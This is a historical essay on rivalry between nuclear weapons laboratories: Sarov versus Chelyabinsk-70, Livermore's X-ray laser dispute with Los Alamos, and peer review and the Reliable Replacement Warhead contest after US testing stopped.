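NTI, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, writes that Chelyabinsk-70 did much of its work in competition with Sarov. But Chelyabinsk-70 mainly produced warheads for submarine missiles, cruise missiles and artillery shells, and it specialised in miniaturisation. So the institutes partly competed and partly divided the work.

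This is very similar to what happened at Livermore, which found its first customers in the Navy and the Army. Both newcomers also took up nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. That their specialisms were so similar under two very different governments suggests that they developed them because they were newcomers. An established laboratory keeps its customers, so a newcomer looks for work that nobody has yet claimed. This explanation is tentative because NTI takes its description of the institute's specialism from the institute's own website.

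Sarov remained the larger laboratory. In the early 1990s it had about 25,000 employees, compared with 16,000 at Chelyabinsk-70, and it could assemble finished warheads as well as prototypes.

The Soviet Union chose between designs differently from the United States. A single ministry ran both institutes, along with the uranium mines, the reactors and the warhead factories, and delivered the finished weapons to the armed forces. Yefim Slavsky headed the ministry for almost thirty years from 1957. An unhappy American laboratory could take its case to the Pentagon or to Congress, as Teller did. A Soviet institute could appeal to the Party leadership, but not to an outside body with a budget and a vote.

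After the Soviet Union collapsed, the minister overseeing Chelyabinsk-70 was for a while also the scientific director of its chief competitor, Sarov. Viktor Mikhailov became Russia's minister of atomic energy in March 1992 and took the Sarov post when Khariton retired that autumn. According to the 1993 study, he appears to have had himself appointed.

How far the institutes examined each other's designs is the least documented part of this history. Reed and Kramish describe veterans at the reunion who had known each other only as names or numbers because secrecy had kept them apart. If secrecy also separated Sarov from Chelyabinsk-70, the institutes would have had difficulty checking each other's designs in detail, and officials in Moscow would have been best able to compare their work. This is an inference from one reunion, and the institutes may have exchanged much more than outsiders know.

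### Two nearly identical bombs

The most vivid account of the rivalry comes from Andrei Sakharov, the physicist at Sarov who did as much as anybody to create the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In the late 1950s he calculated that every megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people. He assumed that even very small doses of radiation do some harm, and added up that harm over an enormous population and many generations.

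Sakharov.space's *Responsibility of the Scientist*, which draws on Andrei Sakharov's memoirs, reports that by autumn 1962 Sarov and Chelyabinsk-70 had arrived at similar designs for a hydrogen warhead. Officials were to test both and then decide which to adopt. Sakharov thought the second test would kill people for nothing and tried to stop it. Officials secretly moved it to an earlier date so that he could not interfere, and he wrote, "I put my face down on my desk and wept."

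Rivalry explains why there were two devices, since each institute needed a test to have a chance of winning, but not why they were so alike. Their similarity probably came from the split of 1955, when a third of Sarov's scientists took the same training and ideas to the Urals. Nothing in Sakharov's account suggests that there was also a rule like the American understanding that Livermore should not copy Los Alamos.

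Richard Nelson's argument for parallel attempts shows how little such a duplicate adds. In the earlier example, a fully independent rival added 24 percentage points to a laboratory's 40 percent chance of success. Suppose instead that two equally promising designs are so similar that they succeed or fail together nine times out of ten. The rival alone succeeds in half of the remaining cases, so it adds 5 points, but the second explosion produces as much fallout as it would if the designs were independent.

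The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* likewise calls the test technically unnecessary. The ministry could have argued that small differences matter, and the American W52, which lost most of its yield after a change of explosive, would have supported the point. Nobody has published the ministry's side of the argument. This account is the recollection of one man, Sakharov, who worked for one of the competing laboratories and wrote his memoirs about two decades later. But he knew the designs and had little to gain by describing his own defeat.

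American openness did not prevent a similar rush of tests by Los Alamos and Livermore that year.

### Who could look in

*Soviet Closed Cities* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) describes how the Soviet authorities removed towns from maps and documents to hide their nuclear work. The laboratories at Sarov and Chelyabinsk-70 were both in such towns. Nobody outside the state could ask whether a test was necessary, because they were not supposed to know who had requested it.

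Chernyshev recalls that rain and strong wind spoiled the plans for the first Soviet test in 1949, and the radioactive cloud travelled several hundred kilometres to the Altai region, where residents still receive compensation. He admits that haste played a part.

Public scrutiny began only after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. Campaigners then demanded an end to testing and the closure of the test sites. Chernyshev still calls their campaign an "anti-nuclear attack", but he says it led Mikhailov's ministry to declassify many documents. In August 1991 the president of Kazakhstan closed the test site near Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union had carried out 467 tests.

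In the United States, Congress commissioned the Drell panel to examine the whole stockpile and asked Ray Kidder to check what his own managers at Livermore had written. These reviews came late, often after the important decisions had been made, but they produced expert judgments that neither American laboratory controlled. The two Soviet laboratories had no comparable reviews.

### Who could complain

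According to PIR Center's interview, Soviet weapons scientists were not afraid to write directly to the country's leaders, and the chemist Nikolai Semyonov began sending Stalin many letters in 1945. In July 1961 Sakharov urged Nikita Khrushchev not to resume nuclear tests. Khrushchev was furious ("Sakharov, don't try to tell us what to do") and resumed them anyway, but Sakharov kept his job.

Restricted Data's *Sakharov's turning point* (2014) recounts that Sakharov for a time had two armed KGB officers as "secretaries", partly to prevent contacts the authorities considered undesirable. In July 1968 a Dutch newspaper published his essay on world affairs. In *Sakharov: Years in Exile*, an extract from his memoirs, he recounts hearing the news on foreign radio four days later and telling Khariton the next morning. Khariton looked crushed and said he had known it would happen. Sakharov left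 for the airport two hours later and never entered his office again. According to Sakharov.space, the authorities had declared him politically unreliable.

Shchelkin published regularly on combustion, his original field, and brought out books in 1963 and 1965, but his role as a founder of Chelyabinsk-70 was secret. Although he had received the country's highest civilian honour three times, Pravda did not print his name and photograph until after his death in November 1968.

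American scientists had more freedom to dissent, but it was limited. The AEC took away Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, after a hearing in which his advice against the hydrogen bomb counted against him. But Los Alamos staff could publicly oppose the clean-bomb campaign in 1957, and weapons designers contradicted each other before senators in 1963. Americans who lost an argument internally could take it to another audience, while Sakharov could appeal only to Khrushchev and, after that, to the foreign press.

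### What earned a reward

A Soviet decree of March 1946 listed specific achievements and the prize for each. Whoever led the development of a proven method of making plutonium, for instance, would receive a million roubles, a Stalin Prize, a nomination as Hero of Socialist Labour and privileges for the family. Chernyshev notes that the government did pay these rewards.

Speed mattered as much as success. Reed and Kramish report that managers set milestones for Stalin's birthday or another symbolic date, whether or not it was safe to proceed by then. Bomb designers lived well, but their superiors might have been killed if the first test had failed. At the Mayak plutonium plant, a young chemist named Liya Sokhina swept up plutonium dust with a broom, without gloves or a mask.

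All of that happened before Chelyabinsk-70 existed, so competition between institutes cannot have caused it. The pressure came from Stalin and from fear of the American monopoly. The Soviet record after 1955 is therefore not proof that rival laboratories neglect safety, because Chelyabinsk-70 inherited those habits.

American laboratories earned contracts and bigger budgets instead of medals, but in both countries the surest way to earn a reward was to deliver a working weapon on time. People in the American laboratories could admit more failure. Photographs of Livermore's bent test tower circulated widely, and the laboratory still doubled its budget. Chernyshev says of 715 Soviet tests that "we had no failures", although commonly cited histories include an unsuccessful test of a torpedo warhead in October 1954.

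### What belongs to rivalry

Rivalry does not explain why weapons designers in both countries wanted nuclear tests. In 1992 Russian designers argued that they needed tests to maintain the quality of their warheads, and President Yeltsin ordered officials to prepare to resume testing if necessary. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore had told President Carter much the same in 1978. Weapons designers value tests whether or not they have a competitor, and adding a second group of designers does not provide an opponent of testing.

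The newer laboratory's search for a niche is more likely to be a true effect of rivalry, because it happened under both the American and Soviet governments. The second claim on the test site is also more likely to be one, since each institute needed its own explosion to win. The 1962 designs were probably alike because of how the ministry staffed Chelyabinsk-70. Rivalry created the duplicate, but secrecy and the single ministry explain the rest of that episode, because they left Sakharov with nobody else to ask.

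Two cases are too few to settle whether rivalry between laboratories helps or harms safety and judgment, and these two were not independent, because each country's laboratories were also racing the other's. Still, the Soviet case suggests that two laboratories do not automatically act as a check on each other. The Soviet Union had two competent institutes, and a senior scientist at one of them objected, but the ministry went ahead.

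### The two institutes today

Both institutes nearly ran out of money when the Soviet Union ended. In the summer of 1993 the average salary at Sarov was worth about $74 a month, and staff had not received it by mid-August. Chelyabinsk-70 turned to fibre optics, nuclear medicine and industrial diamonds, and by early 1992 only about half its research was military. American and Russian weapons scientists then worked together for nearly 25 years to prevent the loss of weapons, materials and experts (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2023).

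Russia kept both laboratories. Chelyabinsk-70 is now the town of Snezhinsk, and its institute, VNIITF, still designs and maintains warheads. In September 2021 its newspaper, Ядерная точка RU (2021), said the institute was reliably fulfilling the state's defence orders. Sarov's institute, VNIIEF, had about 20,000 employees in 2023. Both institutes belong to Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, so the two competitors still have a single owner.

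The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990. When the two institutes disagree about a warhead now, Rosatom has to judge between their calculations, because it cannot explode both designs as the ministry did in 1962.

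## The X-ray laser dispute of the 1980s

While the United States still conducted nuclear tests, officials could settle an argument about a warhead by exploding one, because its yield is fairly easy to measure. In the early 1980s Livermore was testing an X-ray laser, whose output was much harder to measure, and for about a year and a half the laboratory gave Washington incorrect results.

Livermore's design, called Excalibur, was a laser powered by a nuclear bomb. The bomb would explode in space, and the laser would turn part of its energy into narrow beams of X-rays, each aimed at a different Soviet missile. X-rays do not travel far through air, so the beams would have to hit the missiles above the atmosphere, within minutes of launch and ideally before they released their warheads. Enthusiasts thought one bomb might stop dozens of missiles, which could have made defence cheaper than attack.

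Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* traces the idea to the early 1970s, when Congress asked the weapons laboratories whether they could do anything with nuclear technology besides design warheads. Lowell Wood, one of the two Livermore physicists who thought of it, was a protégé of Edward Teller. Teller had long ago stepped down as director of the laboratory he helped to found, but he still worked there and could get a meeting at the White House. The X-ray laser became much more important in March 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence that the press called Star Wars.

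### What the tests seemed to show

Livermore ran every laser experiment in this table except the August 1984 one, which Los Alamos added to one of its own tests. Livermore's first experiment, in 1978, was done during a nuclear test that had another purpose.

| Date | What scientists reported at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| September 1978 | Nothing, because equipment failed | Livermore planned a dedicated test |
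| November 1980 | Two versions of the laser worked | Livermore pursued the brighter one |
| March 1983 | Nothing, because the sensors failed | Livermore repeated the experiment |
| December 1983 | The laser worked, close to predictions | The brightness figures proved unreliable |
| August 1984 (Los Alamos) | Little or no laser light | Livermore kept its own figures for almost a year |
| March 1985 | A huge gain in brightness | Livermore revised the results that summer |
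| December 1985 | A dimmer beam than scientists had expected | The finding stood |
| September 1986 | A better-focused beam | The next test contradicted it |
| April 1987 | A beam too wide for long-range use | Weapon development ended the next year |

The mistake was in the measuring equipment. Livermore judged the beam's brightness from the glow of small reflectors that the beam struck. But the explosion also heated the reflectors and made them glow, and scientists credited some of that extra light to the laser. Nobody had calibrated the reflectors to separate the two sources of light.

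### Teller's letters

On 22 December 1983, six days after the first test that seemed to confirm the predictions, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser. He said that three measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with them and that the laser was ready for engineering. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reconstructs this correspondence. Teller later explained that, to a theorist, the scientific question was whether such a laser could exist, and everything after that was engineering.

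Roy Woodruff, the Livermore associate director responsible for the laser, disagreed. He drafted a letter telling Keyworth that many physics questions remained open and that nobody had established a military use. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that he not send it.

A year later Teller made much stronger claims. By then Livermore theorists had worked out a far brighter version of the laser on paper, called Super-Excalibur, but nobody had carried out a nuclear test of the concept. On 28 December 1984 Teller described it to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, and Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator. He told Nitze that a single module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down every Soviet land-based missile in its view.

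Nitze was about to leave for talks with the Soviet Union, and his *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* records Teller's worry that the trip would restrict Livermore. Teller said there was a real possibility of new developments within three years and offered to send Wood to Washington with a classified letter.

Woodruff drafted another correction. At the current level of funding, he wrote, Livermore could not reach even the original Excalibur's brightness before 2000. With about $150 million a year for several years it could, but a complete weapon would then cost several billion dollars more. He called the desk-sized weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel stopped this letter too, because he did not want Woodruff discussing budgets with Nitze. He suggested that Woodruff make his case in person. Woodruff did so for two hours in February 1985, but left nothing in writing.

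Batzel's excuse for stopping the 1983 letter was that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". He was right about Keyworth, a former head of the physics division at Los Alamos. In June 1985 Keyworth warned the White House chief of staff about Wood's "rather startling claims" and called the weapon's feasibility uncertain (Keyworth, 1985, *Dr. Edward Teller's Visit With the President*). But Nitze, McFarlane and William Casey, the director of the CIA, were not physicists and could not have spotted the exaggeration for themselves, so they needed the correction most. Wood briefed Casey in April 1985 using results from the March test that Livermore later found to be incorrect, and Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey.

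They also had some reason to trust Teller. In 1956 he had promised the Navy a warhead that Los Alamos thought too ambitious, and Livermore had more or less delivered it.

### Money

Keyworth expected Teller to ask Reagan for $50–80 million for underground experiments. Press accounts later reported that Teller told SDI officials in September 1985 that the president had agreed to $100 million. Reagan's diary for the day he met Teller mentions congressional cuts to research funds but no such promise. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) found that the Pentagon was giving the weapons laboratories $38 million that year, including $20 million for Livermore's X-ray laser, and proposed to transfer another $62 million. The two sums total $100 million, which is consistent with the press accounts but does not prove them.

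The whole programme cost more than $100 million a year by late 1985. A widely repeated figure for its peak is $349 million, in 1987. That figure probably includes other laboratories or related work, because the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Cut Spells 'Turning Point' for Livermore Lab* reported that all missile defence work took at most a fifth of Livermore's $870 million budget, or about $174 million.

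### What happened to Woodruff

Woodruff resigned his post on 29 October 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab* reports that when a reporter asked whether his resignation was connected to a Science magazine article about defects in the laser programme, he said the two were "absolutely unconnected".

Woodruff's real reasons came out two years later, when somebody leaked a grievance he had sent to the president of the University of California, which ran the laboratory. The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) quotes it at length. Woodruff wrote that staying on would have lent his "personal technical credibility" to statements by Teller and Wood that he thought wrong. He accused Batzel of downgrading him to an entry-level analyst and barring him from work that would make him visible. He called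 his new windowless office "Gorky West", after the city where the Soviet government had exiled Andrei Sakharov.

The university's inquiry called the dispute "a valid difference of opinion". In December 1987, after the publicity, Livermore put Woodruff in charge of its work on treaty verification. He moved to Los Alamos in 1990, a choice Sakharov did not have. A second laboratory that will hire a dissenter is a benefit of rivalry unrelated to weapons design.

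Woodruff was right to object that Teller was promising a weapon when the laboratory still had basic physics to do, and his objection would have held even if every measurement had been accurate. But he did not catch the measurement error. In January 1984, two weeks after drafting his first correction, he sent Keyworth and other officials a memorandum that described two of the three disputed measurements as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions".

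### Who caught the error?

George Maenchen seems to have been the first to raise the issue, in a memo he circulated soon after the December 1983 test. He worked on the laser at Livermore, and *Star Wars Research in the Cold War* (Ramos 2015) identifies him as a group leader there. The book is a memoir by the historian of Livermore's founding, who joined the programme in 1981.

In an August 1984 test, Los Alamos measured the laser in a different way and found little or no laser light. Paul Robinson, a senior manager there, then wrote to Livermore that he doubted anybody had demonstrated the laser, and that Livermore's managers were losing credibility by not standing up to Teller and Wood. Los Alamos physicists also reviewed the results of the March 1985 test and found the reflector problem again.

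By the summer, an internal Livermore review had agreed with them. Livermore had briefed the SDI office on the March results in June and had to brief it again in July with revised figures. JASON, a group of outside scientists who advise the government on defence, reviewed the programme in September and reached a similar conclusion.

The National Academies committee credits the rival laboratory, Los Alamos (LANL), writing that the concept "was shown by LANL to be infeasible". That is too generous to Los Alamos. A Livermore scientist noticed the problem, and Los Alamos contributed a separate measurement by people who had no part in the first one, which an internal memo could not provide. But Los Alamos had shown that Livermore's evidence was bad, not that the weapon could not work. In 1986 the reviewers whom the GAO interviewed, including the critics named in the press, generally supported continuing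 the programme.

The Los Angeles Times reported in *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of 'Star Wars' Laser Test* that thirty members of Congress had asked the Pentagon to postpone Livermore's $30 million test, planned for December 1985, until the laboratory had fixed a faulty instrument. The Pentagon refused, saying that the next test would address the problems of the last one. The newspaper's editorial *Shadow Over 'Star Wars'* noted that critics suspected the hurry was political, since a new instrument would have taken six months to a year.

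The GAO saw no need for a delay, and later events supported that view. Livermore changed its equipment and ran the test, and the results were disappointing. The critics were right about the old data, but Livermore correctly argued that another test could improve on it.

Los Alamos was also less of an outsider than its reputation in this dispute suggests. Its staff had helped to write the 1984 plan that forecast success for Excalibur, and it received a small share of the laser money. It was working on nuclear anti-missile weapons of its own, which gave it a motive to doubt Livermore's. Its scientists did not all agree, either. In April 1987 the American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, published a study concluding that it would take at least ten years of research just to decide whether beam weapons were feasible. According to The Scientist's *The APS Report Weathers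 Its Critics*, only two scientists challenged the study on technical grounds. One was Wood, and the other was Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos.

The government ended work on the X-ray laser as a weapon in 1988, though underground tests continued until the halt of 1992.

### The 1988 inquiry

George Brown, a congressman from California, asked the GAO to investigate Woodruff's charges. The GAO's June 1988 report disappointed Woodruff's supporters. The agency found that most of the claims Woodruff objected to resembled Livermore's official statements, including his own. The Livermore scientists it interviewed disagreed about whether Teller and Wood had been accurate.

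The GAO's method explains much of this. The GAO used the laboratory's official statements as its standard without checking them, and did not try to decide whether anyone was correct. If the whole laboratory was too optimistic, as its own revised figures suggest, the comparison would make Teller look normal. The report establishes what people wrote and when, and which letters Batzel held back.

Pete Stark, another California congressman, called the report inaccurate, misleading and biased, and demanded a retraction. The GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989). FoundSF's *UC Berkeley*, an account hostile to the laboratory, adds that five of the eight scientists interviewed said the GAO had misrepresented them. If true, this would damage the report's credibility, but the claim needs a better source.

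The Energy Department had already commissioned its own reviews in 1987 from John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and George Dacey, a former president of Sandia. Both found Teller and Wood optimistic, but neither thought the two men had claimed to speak for the laboratory. Dacey conceded that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had put more of his views in writing.

### Was it a fair hedge?

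Defenders of the programme say the research was worth doing even if no weapon came of it. Writing from inside Livermore, Brown (1990) argues in *Requirements for the Development of Advanced Nuclear Weapon Concepts* that the United States needed to know what the Soviet Union might build, since an X-ray laser could destroy American satellites and defences as easily as missiles. Inspectors could not verify a ban on laboratory research, he argues, so the only way to find out was to try. Brown, who co-wrote the 1987 report on stockpile reliability, acknowledged that the remaining problems were still mostly in the physics.

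White House officials took the same view. Keyworth called the work a "hedge" against Soviet breakthroughs and wrote that officials had deliberately played down its role in SDI, partly because the laser was a nuclear weapon and would be most useful in a surprise attack.

This argument supports the research but does little to defend the letters. It makes the measurement error more serious, because if the purpose was to learn what the Soviets could do, a test that exaggerated the laser's brightness would also exaggerate the Soviet threat.

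Defenders also blame officials for the overselling. Teller's letters contained qualifiers, such as "considerable luck", and in February 1986 Batzel told a congressional committee that no data supported the desk-sized weapon. Five officials who had heard the claims, including Nitze and McFarlane, told Foster that they did not feel misled. But people seldom admit they were fooled, and the most extravagant claim is in Teller's own letter. Keyworth, the official who left the clearest record, was more cautious than the scientists.

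### With only one laboratory

If Livermore had been the only weapons laboratory, Maenchen would presumably still have written his memo, JASON could still have reviewed the data, and the December 1985 test might have gone ahead on the same date. But there would have been no August 1984 measurement, because only another laboratory with its own test programme could have made it.

That measurement had less effect than it should have. Teller wrote to Nitze and McFarlane four months later, and Wood briefed the CIA eight months after the measurement. Los Alamos could criticise, but Livermore didn't have to answer, and the two laboratories had no routine system of peer review like the one that developed after 1992. Los Alamos's doubts probably hastened Livermore's internal review, although no document published so far proves it.

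It is also unclear whether competition between laboratories caused the exaggeration. Livermore's laser was competing for SDI money mainly with other kinds of missile defence, such as rockets and non-nuclear lasers, and Teller had been making bold forecasts since before Livermore existed. If there had been only one laboratory and Teller had worked there, it might well have made the same claims, and one fewer group of physicists would have been able to contradict them.

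### Why secrecy slowed the check

Almost everything about the laser was secret, so only people with clearances could check the figures, and most of them worked for the government or its contractors. In 1986 the GAO told Congress that the instrument had no "design flaw" as such, but said it could not explain why in an unclassified document, so readers could not check the claim. The American Physical Society's panel did get access to classified material, but its study took 18 months, and government censors needed several more months to clear it for publication.

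The secrecy rules also constrained the two sides unequally. When a reporter asked Woodruff in 1987 which of Teller's statements were false, he replied that the information was "legitimately classified" and that the reporter would never know. Teller was less careful. In the Los Angeles Times piece *Pssst. Want to Know a Secret?*, journalist Robert Scheer recalls running into him at San Jose airport in April 1985, about two weeks after the big test. Speaking into Scheer's tape recorder, Teller implied that the test had been a success.

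In July 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington visited Livermore and complained that Woodruff's criticism had damaged the laboratory. The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* quotes him as saying, "I think all this needs to be fought out inside the lab." Woodruff had fought the dispute inside the laboratory for almost two years before he resigned.

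## Peer review and design contests since nuclear testing stopped

When Los Alamos scientists doubted Livermore's X-ray laser in 1984, Livermore did not have to answer them, and both sides could wait for the next nuclear test. After testing stopped in September 1992, designers who disagreed about whether an old warhead would still work could no longer settle the question with a test.

The government responded with stockpile stewardship, a programme that keeps warheads reliable through computation and experiment. It paid for some of the world's fastest computers, a giant laser at Livermore and an X-ray machine at Los Alamos for studying explosive experiments. Factories replace worn parts with copies as close as possible to the originals. Bartman reports that Bruce Goodwin, who ran Livermore's nuclear weapons work, compared the task to inheriting a car that nobody has started for 40 years and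 guaranteeing, without ever running the engine, that it will start every time.

After nuclear testing stopped, the laboratories had to rely on expert criticism to replace much of what tests had provided. The National Academies committee found that each of the three laboratories takes part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year. About half involve only one laboratory, and the rest include people from another laboratory or from outside the weapons programme.

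### The yearly letter

In August 1995, President Clinton announced that the United States would negotiate a complete test ban. He reserved the right to leave the treaty if the country could no longer vouch for a warhead it considered critical, so he ordered a yearly assessment of every warhead type. Congress later made the assessment a legal requirement.

*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how annual assessment works at Los Alamos. Staff write a report on each weapon the laboratory is responsible for, summarising existing results without new calculations. A "red team" of experts from all three laboratories challenges the reports. Separately, four Livermore teams assess the four Los Alamos weapons, using Livermore's own models and computer codes, and brief the Los Alamos director in August.

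The director then signs a letter by 30 September, which must include whether any problem requires a nuclear test and a summary of what the red team and the Livermore teams found. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, nobody can change the details once the letter leaves the laboratory. The letter goes to the secretaries of energy and defense and then to the president, who forwards it to Congress by 15 March. Los Alamos had no such guaranteed way to get its doubts about the X-ray laser to Washington.

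The system still leaves a lot to the director. The Livermore teams report to the head of the laboratory whose work they are criticising, and their written reports arrive in December, after the letter has gone out. The National Academies committee likes this arrangement because people can speak frankly when no money depends on the result and neither laboratory wins or loses. But it also means that outsiders see the criticism mainly in the director's summary.

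### Separate codes on a shared computer

Since the 1990s the laboratories have increasingly shared equipment. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia split time equally on Sierra, a supercomputer at Livermore, according to Bartman. But Livermore and Los Alamos each write their own programs for simulating a nuclear explosion. "We make a very explicit decision to keep those codes separate," said Mark Herrmann, who directs weapons physics at Livermore.

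A simulation only approximates reality. Programmers choose a numerical method, and physicists fill gaps in the data with assumptions about how materials behave at extreme pressures. The laboratories long used different descriptions of how plutonium responds to pressure. Both laboratories trust a result more when their simulations agree despite such differences. If the simulations disagree, somebody has probably made a bad assumption, and the teams look for it.

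The laboratories compared their plutonium models with the data, which resolved some long-standing differences and improved both laboratories' models. But each disagreement they settle makes their models a little more alike. Staff also move between the laboratories, and the Energy Department has encouraged them to share codes and methods. The committee reported concerns that this was eroding their independence and advised the directors to watch who sits on review panels.

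### What independence is worth

Suppose a reviewer misses one flaw in ten. If a second reviewer is equally good and completely independent, both will miss a given flaw one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

Shared assumptions make a second reviewer less useful, just as they do a second design attempt. Suppose each reviewer misses one flaw in ten. If they catch or miss the same flaws half the time and judge independently otherwise, the share of flaws that both miss is (0.1 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.055, about one in eighteen. The table extends the example.

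| Reviewers | Flaws that get through |
|---|---|
| One | 1 in 10 |
| Two, fully independent | 1 in 100 |
| Two, sharing a blind spot half the time | about 1 in 18 |
| Three, sharing a blind spot half the time | about 1 in 20 |
| Two, sharing a blind spot a quarter of the time | about 1 in 31 |

Making the two existing reviewers less alike improves peer review much more than adding a third with the same blind spots, which barely helps. That is a good reason to pay for two sets of simulation codes.

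In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that two government agencies doing the same job can protect the public, provided that one can fail without causing the other to fail. Reformers usually treated such overlap as waste. Landau borrowed the idea from engineering, where designers build reliable systems out of unreliable parts by adding spares, such as a second braking system in a car.

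Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, later described three ways this protection fails. A single cause may make both parts fail. People may shirk because they assume somebody else is checking. And an organisation that feels protected may take bigger risks, which uses up the extra safety.

The laboratories are most vulnerable to failure from a common cause, since both rely on records of the same thousand or so tests. The evidence on shirking is more encouraging. According to the National Academies committee, the largest benefit of a review may come before it starts, when designers recalculate everything they will have to defend and find their own mistakes. Designers also have little room to take risks, because they copy old parts as closely as possible.

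Adding a second reviewer also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly condemns one sound design in twenty, two independent reviewers will raise at least one false alarm for nearly one sound design in ten. Washington Monthly reports that at the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists reviewed Los Alamos's W88 warhead, wrongly concluded that it was unsafe and advised against building it, which Los Alamos took as an insult.

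### The W76: a doubt that no test could settle

Los Alamos designed the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, in the early 1970s. By 2005 it made up about 1,500 of the country's 5,000 active warheads, so a serious flaw in it would have mattered more than one in any other type.

It was also the first warhead to get a thorough review after testing stopped. In 1996 and 1997 one team from Los Alamos and another from Livermore, each with its own Sandia engineers, separately studied its design, test history and inspection records. The laboratories never repeated the exercise on that scale, because people found it cumbersome.

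Richard Morse, a physicist who had directed advanced bomb concepts at Los Alamos, returned in 1996 to help with the assessment. He came to believe that a basic design flaw would probably make the W76 warhead fail. *A Fierce Debate on Atom Bombs From Cold War* (Broad, 2005), a New York Times article, reports his claim that he was soon "disinvited" from the review. Everet Beckner, the federal official in charge of the stockpile, said the joint review had found that the W76 "looks like a pretty good weapon".

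In March 2004 Morse led a group of critics, all current or former Los Alamos scientists, at a secret meeting with laboratory and federal officials. Morse called it "a verbal mud-wrestling match" and said the officials would not be candid. Beckner came away with "high confidence" in the warhead.

The officials had the better evidence, since the W76 had worked in tests in Nevada and two teams had examined it. Livermore's reviewers had good reason to expose a flaw in their rival's most numerous warhead, and Broad does not report that any of them agreed with Morse. But a few successful tests cannot rule out a fault that appears only in some units, and the details are secret.

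This dissent came from people who had worked at the laboratory that designed the weapon, not from rivalry, just as the first warning about the X-ray laser had come from inside Livermore. Doubts about the W76 also suited both laboratories in one respect. Lewis (2005), in *W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, called the warhead "the perfect excuse" for anyone who wanted to resume testing or design new weapons.

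### A contest with no explosion at the end

Late in 2004 Congress gave the weapons programme $9 million that nobody had requested, to start work on a Reliable Replacement Warhead. Its main sponsor, David Hobson, a Republican congressman from Ohio, wanted a smaller stockpile and fewer weapons plants. The NNSA feared that decades of small repairs would eventually undermine confidence in the existing warheads, because Cold War designers had saved weight by working close to the point at which a warhead fails. It argued that a new warhead could be heavier, with a wider margin against failure.

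The Defense Department asked for a design contest instead of a joint project, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (2009). Los Alamos worked with Sandia's New Mexico branch, and Livermore with Sandia's California branch. The two teams had 18 months from May 2005 to design a replacement for the W76 warhead with nearly the same yield.

The scoring reversed an important Cold War priority. In 1987 size and weight had ranked second only to nuclear safety. The Research Service's earlier report, *Nuclear Warheads* (2007), gives the new order. Safety came first and security, meaning protection against unauthorised use, came second. Seven other criteria had no ranking:

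- ability to certify the warhead without a nuclear test
- cost
- longevity
- ease of manufacture
- reliability
- ability to survive nearby nuclear explosions
- yield

Reliability was only one of seven unranked criteria for the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The head of the NNSA, Linton Brooks, insisted that existing warheads were already reliable.

Each laboratory had a team of about 20 people, with several hundred more helping part-time. "I have to tell them to go home," said Joseph Martz, who led the Los Alamos team, in the Los Angeles Times' *Rival U.S. Labs in Arms Race to Build Safer Nuclear Bomb* (2006). Los Alamos showed officials its warhead in virtual reality, and Livermore built models they could hold. In March 2006 each laboratory submitted a proposal of more than 1,000 pages.

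Livermore won the contest on 2 March 2007. Both designs met every requirement, but officials were more confident that they could certify Livermore's without a nuclear test, because it was closer to devices the country had already tested. Physics Today's *LLNL gets RRW* (2007) reports that Thomas D'Agostino, then acting head of the NNSA, called past test data "the gold standard". According to the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, the agency planned to keep developing some features of the more novel Los Alamos design in parallel.

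This was a sensible choice, but it shows what a contest loses without tests. Richard Nelson's case for parallel attempts depends on being able to try unlikely ideas cheaply. When nobody can try them, the judges have to favour the entry most like an older design. Safety and security came first on the official list of criteria, but once both designs met those requirements, a criterion that the list had not ranked decided the contest.

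The contest also damaged relations. The NNSA had promised "intensive peer review" before it chose a design. In practice, each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting attended by defence officials and the designers' own managers. The National Academies committee found that the criticism substantially improved both designs, but that airing it early in the process, in front of the customer, caused resentment between the laboratories and mistrust of the NNSA that remained in 2015.

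### Why Congress stopped it

For its 2008 budget, the NNSA asked for $88.8 million to continue the project. Congress provided no money, and on 26 December 2007 the agency told the laboratories to stop technical work. Congress refused a request for $10 million the next year, and the Obama administration cancelled the programme in 2009.

The main objection was political. A House committee said it was premature to design a new warhead before the government had explained what its nuclear weapons were for and why it needed this one. Peter Visclosky, the Indiana Democrat whose subcommittee controlled the warhead's funding, made the same complaint on the day of the award, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Livermore is picked to build new H-bomb*.

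The technical argument for the new warhead had also weakened. The NNSA had estimated that the plutonium cores in existing warheads would last at least 45 to 60 years, but in November 2006 a JASON study put the minimum for most types at more than a century. This made it much less urgent to build the new warhead, which would require new cores.

Supporters promised that the new warhead would save money, but AAAS (2007), a study for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, concluded that the programme would probably raise costs in the near term. The study's panel included three former laboratory directors. Sidney Drell, who had led the 1990 review of warhead safety, thought no president would rely on an untested new warhead without resuming tests. He supported continued research on the designs, as long as it did not commit the country to building them.

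In November 2006 Hobson complained that the Energy Department was refusing to study a plan to consolidate its weapons plants, and said that without such reform "there is no deal".

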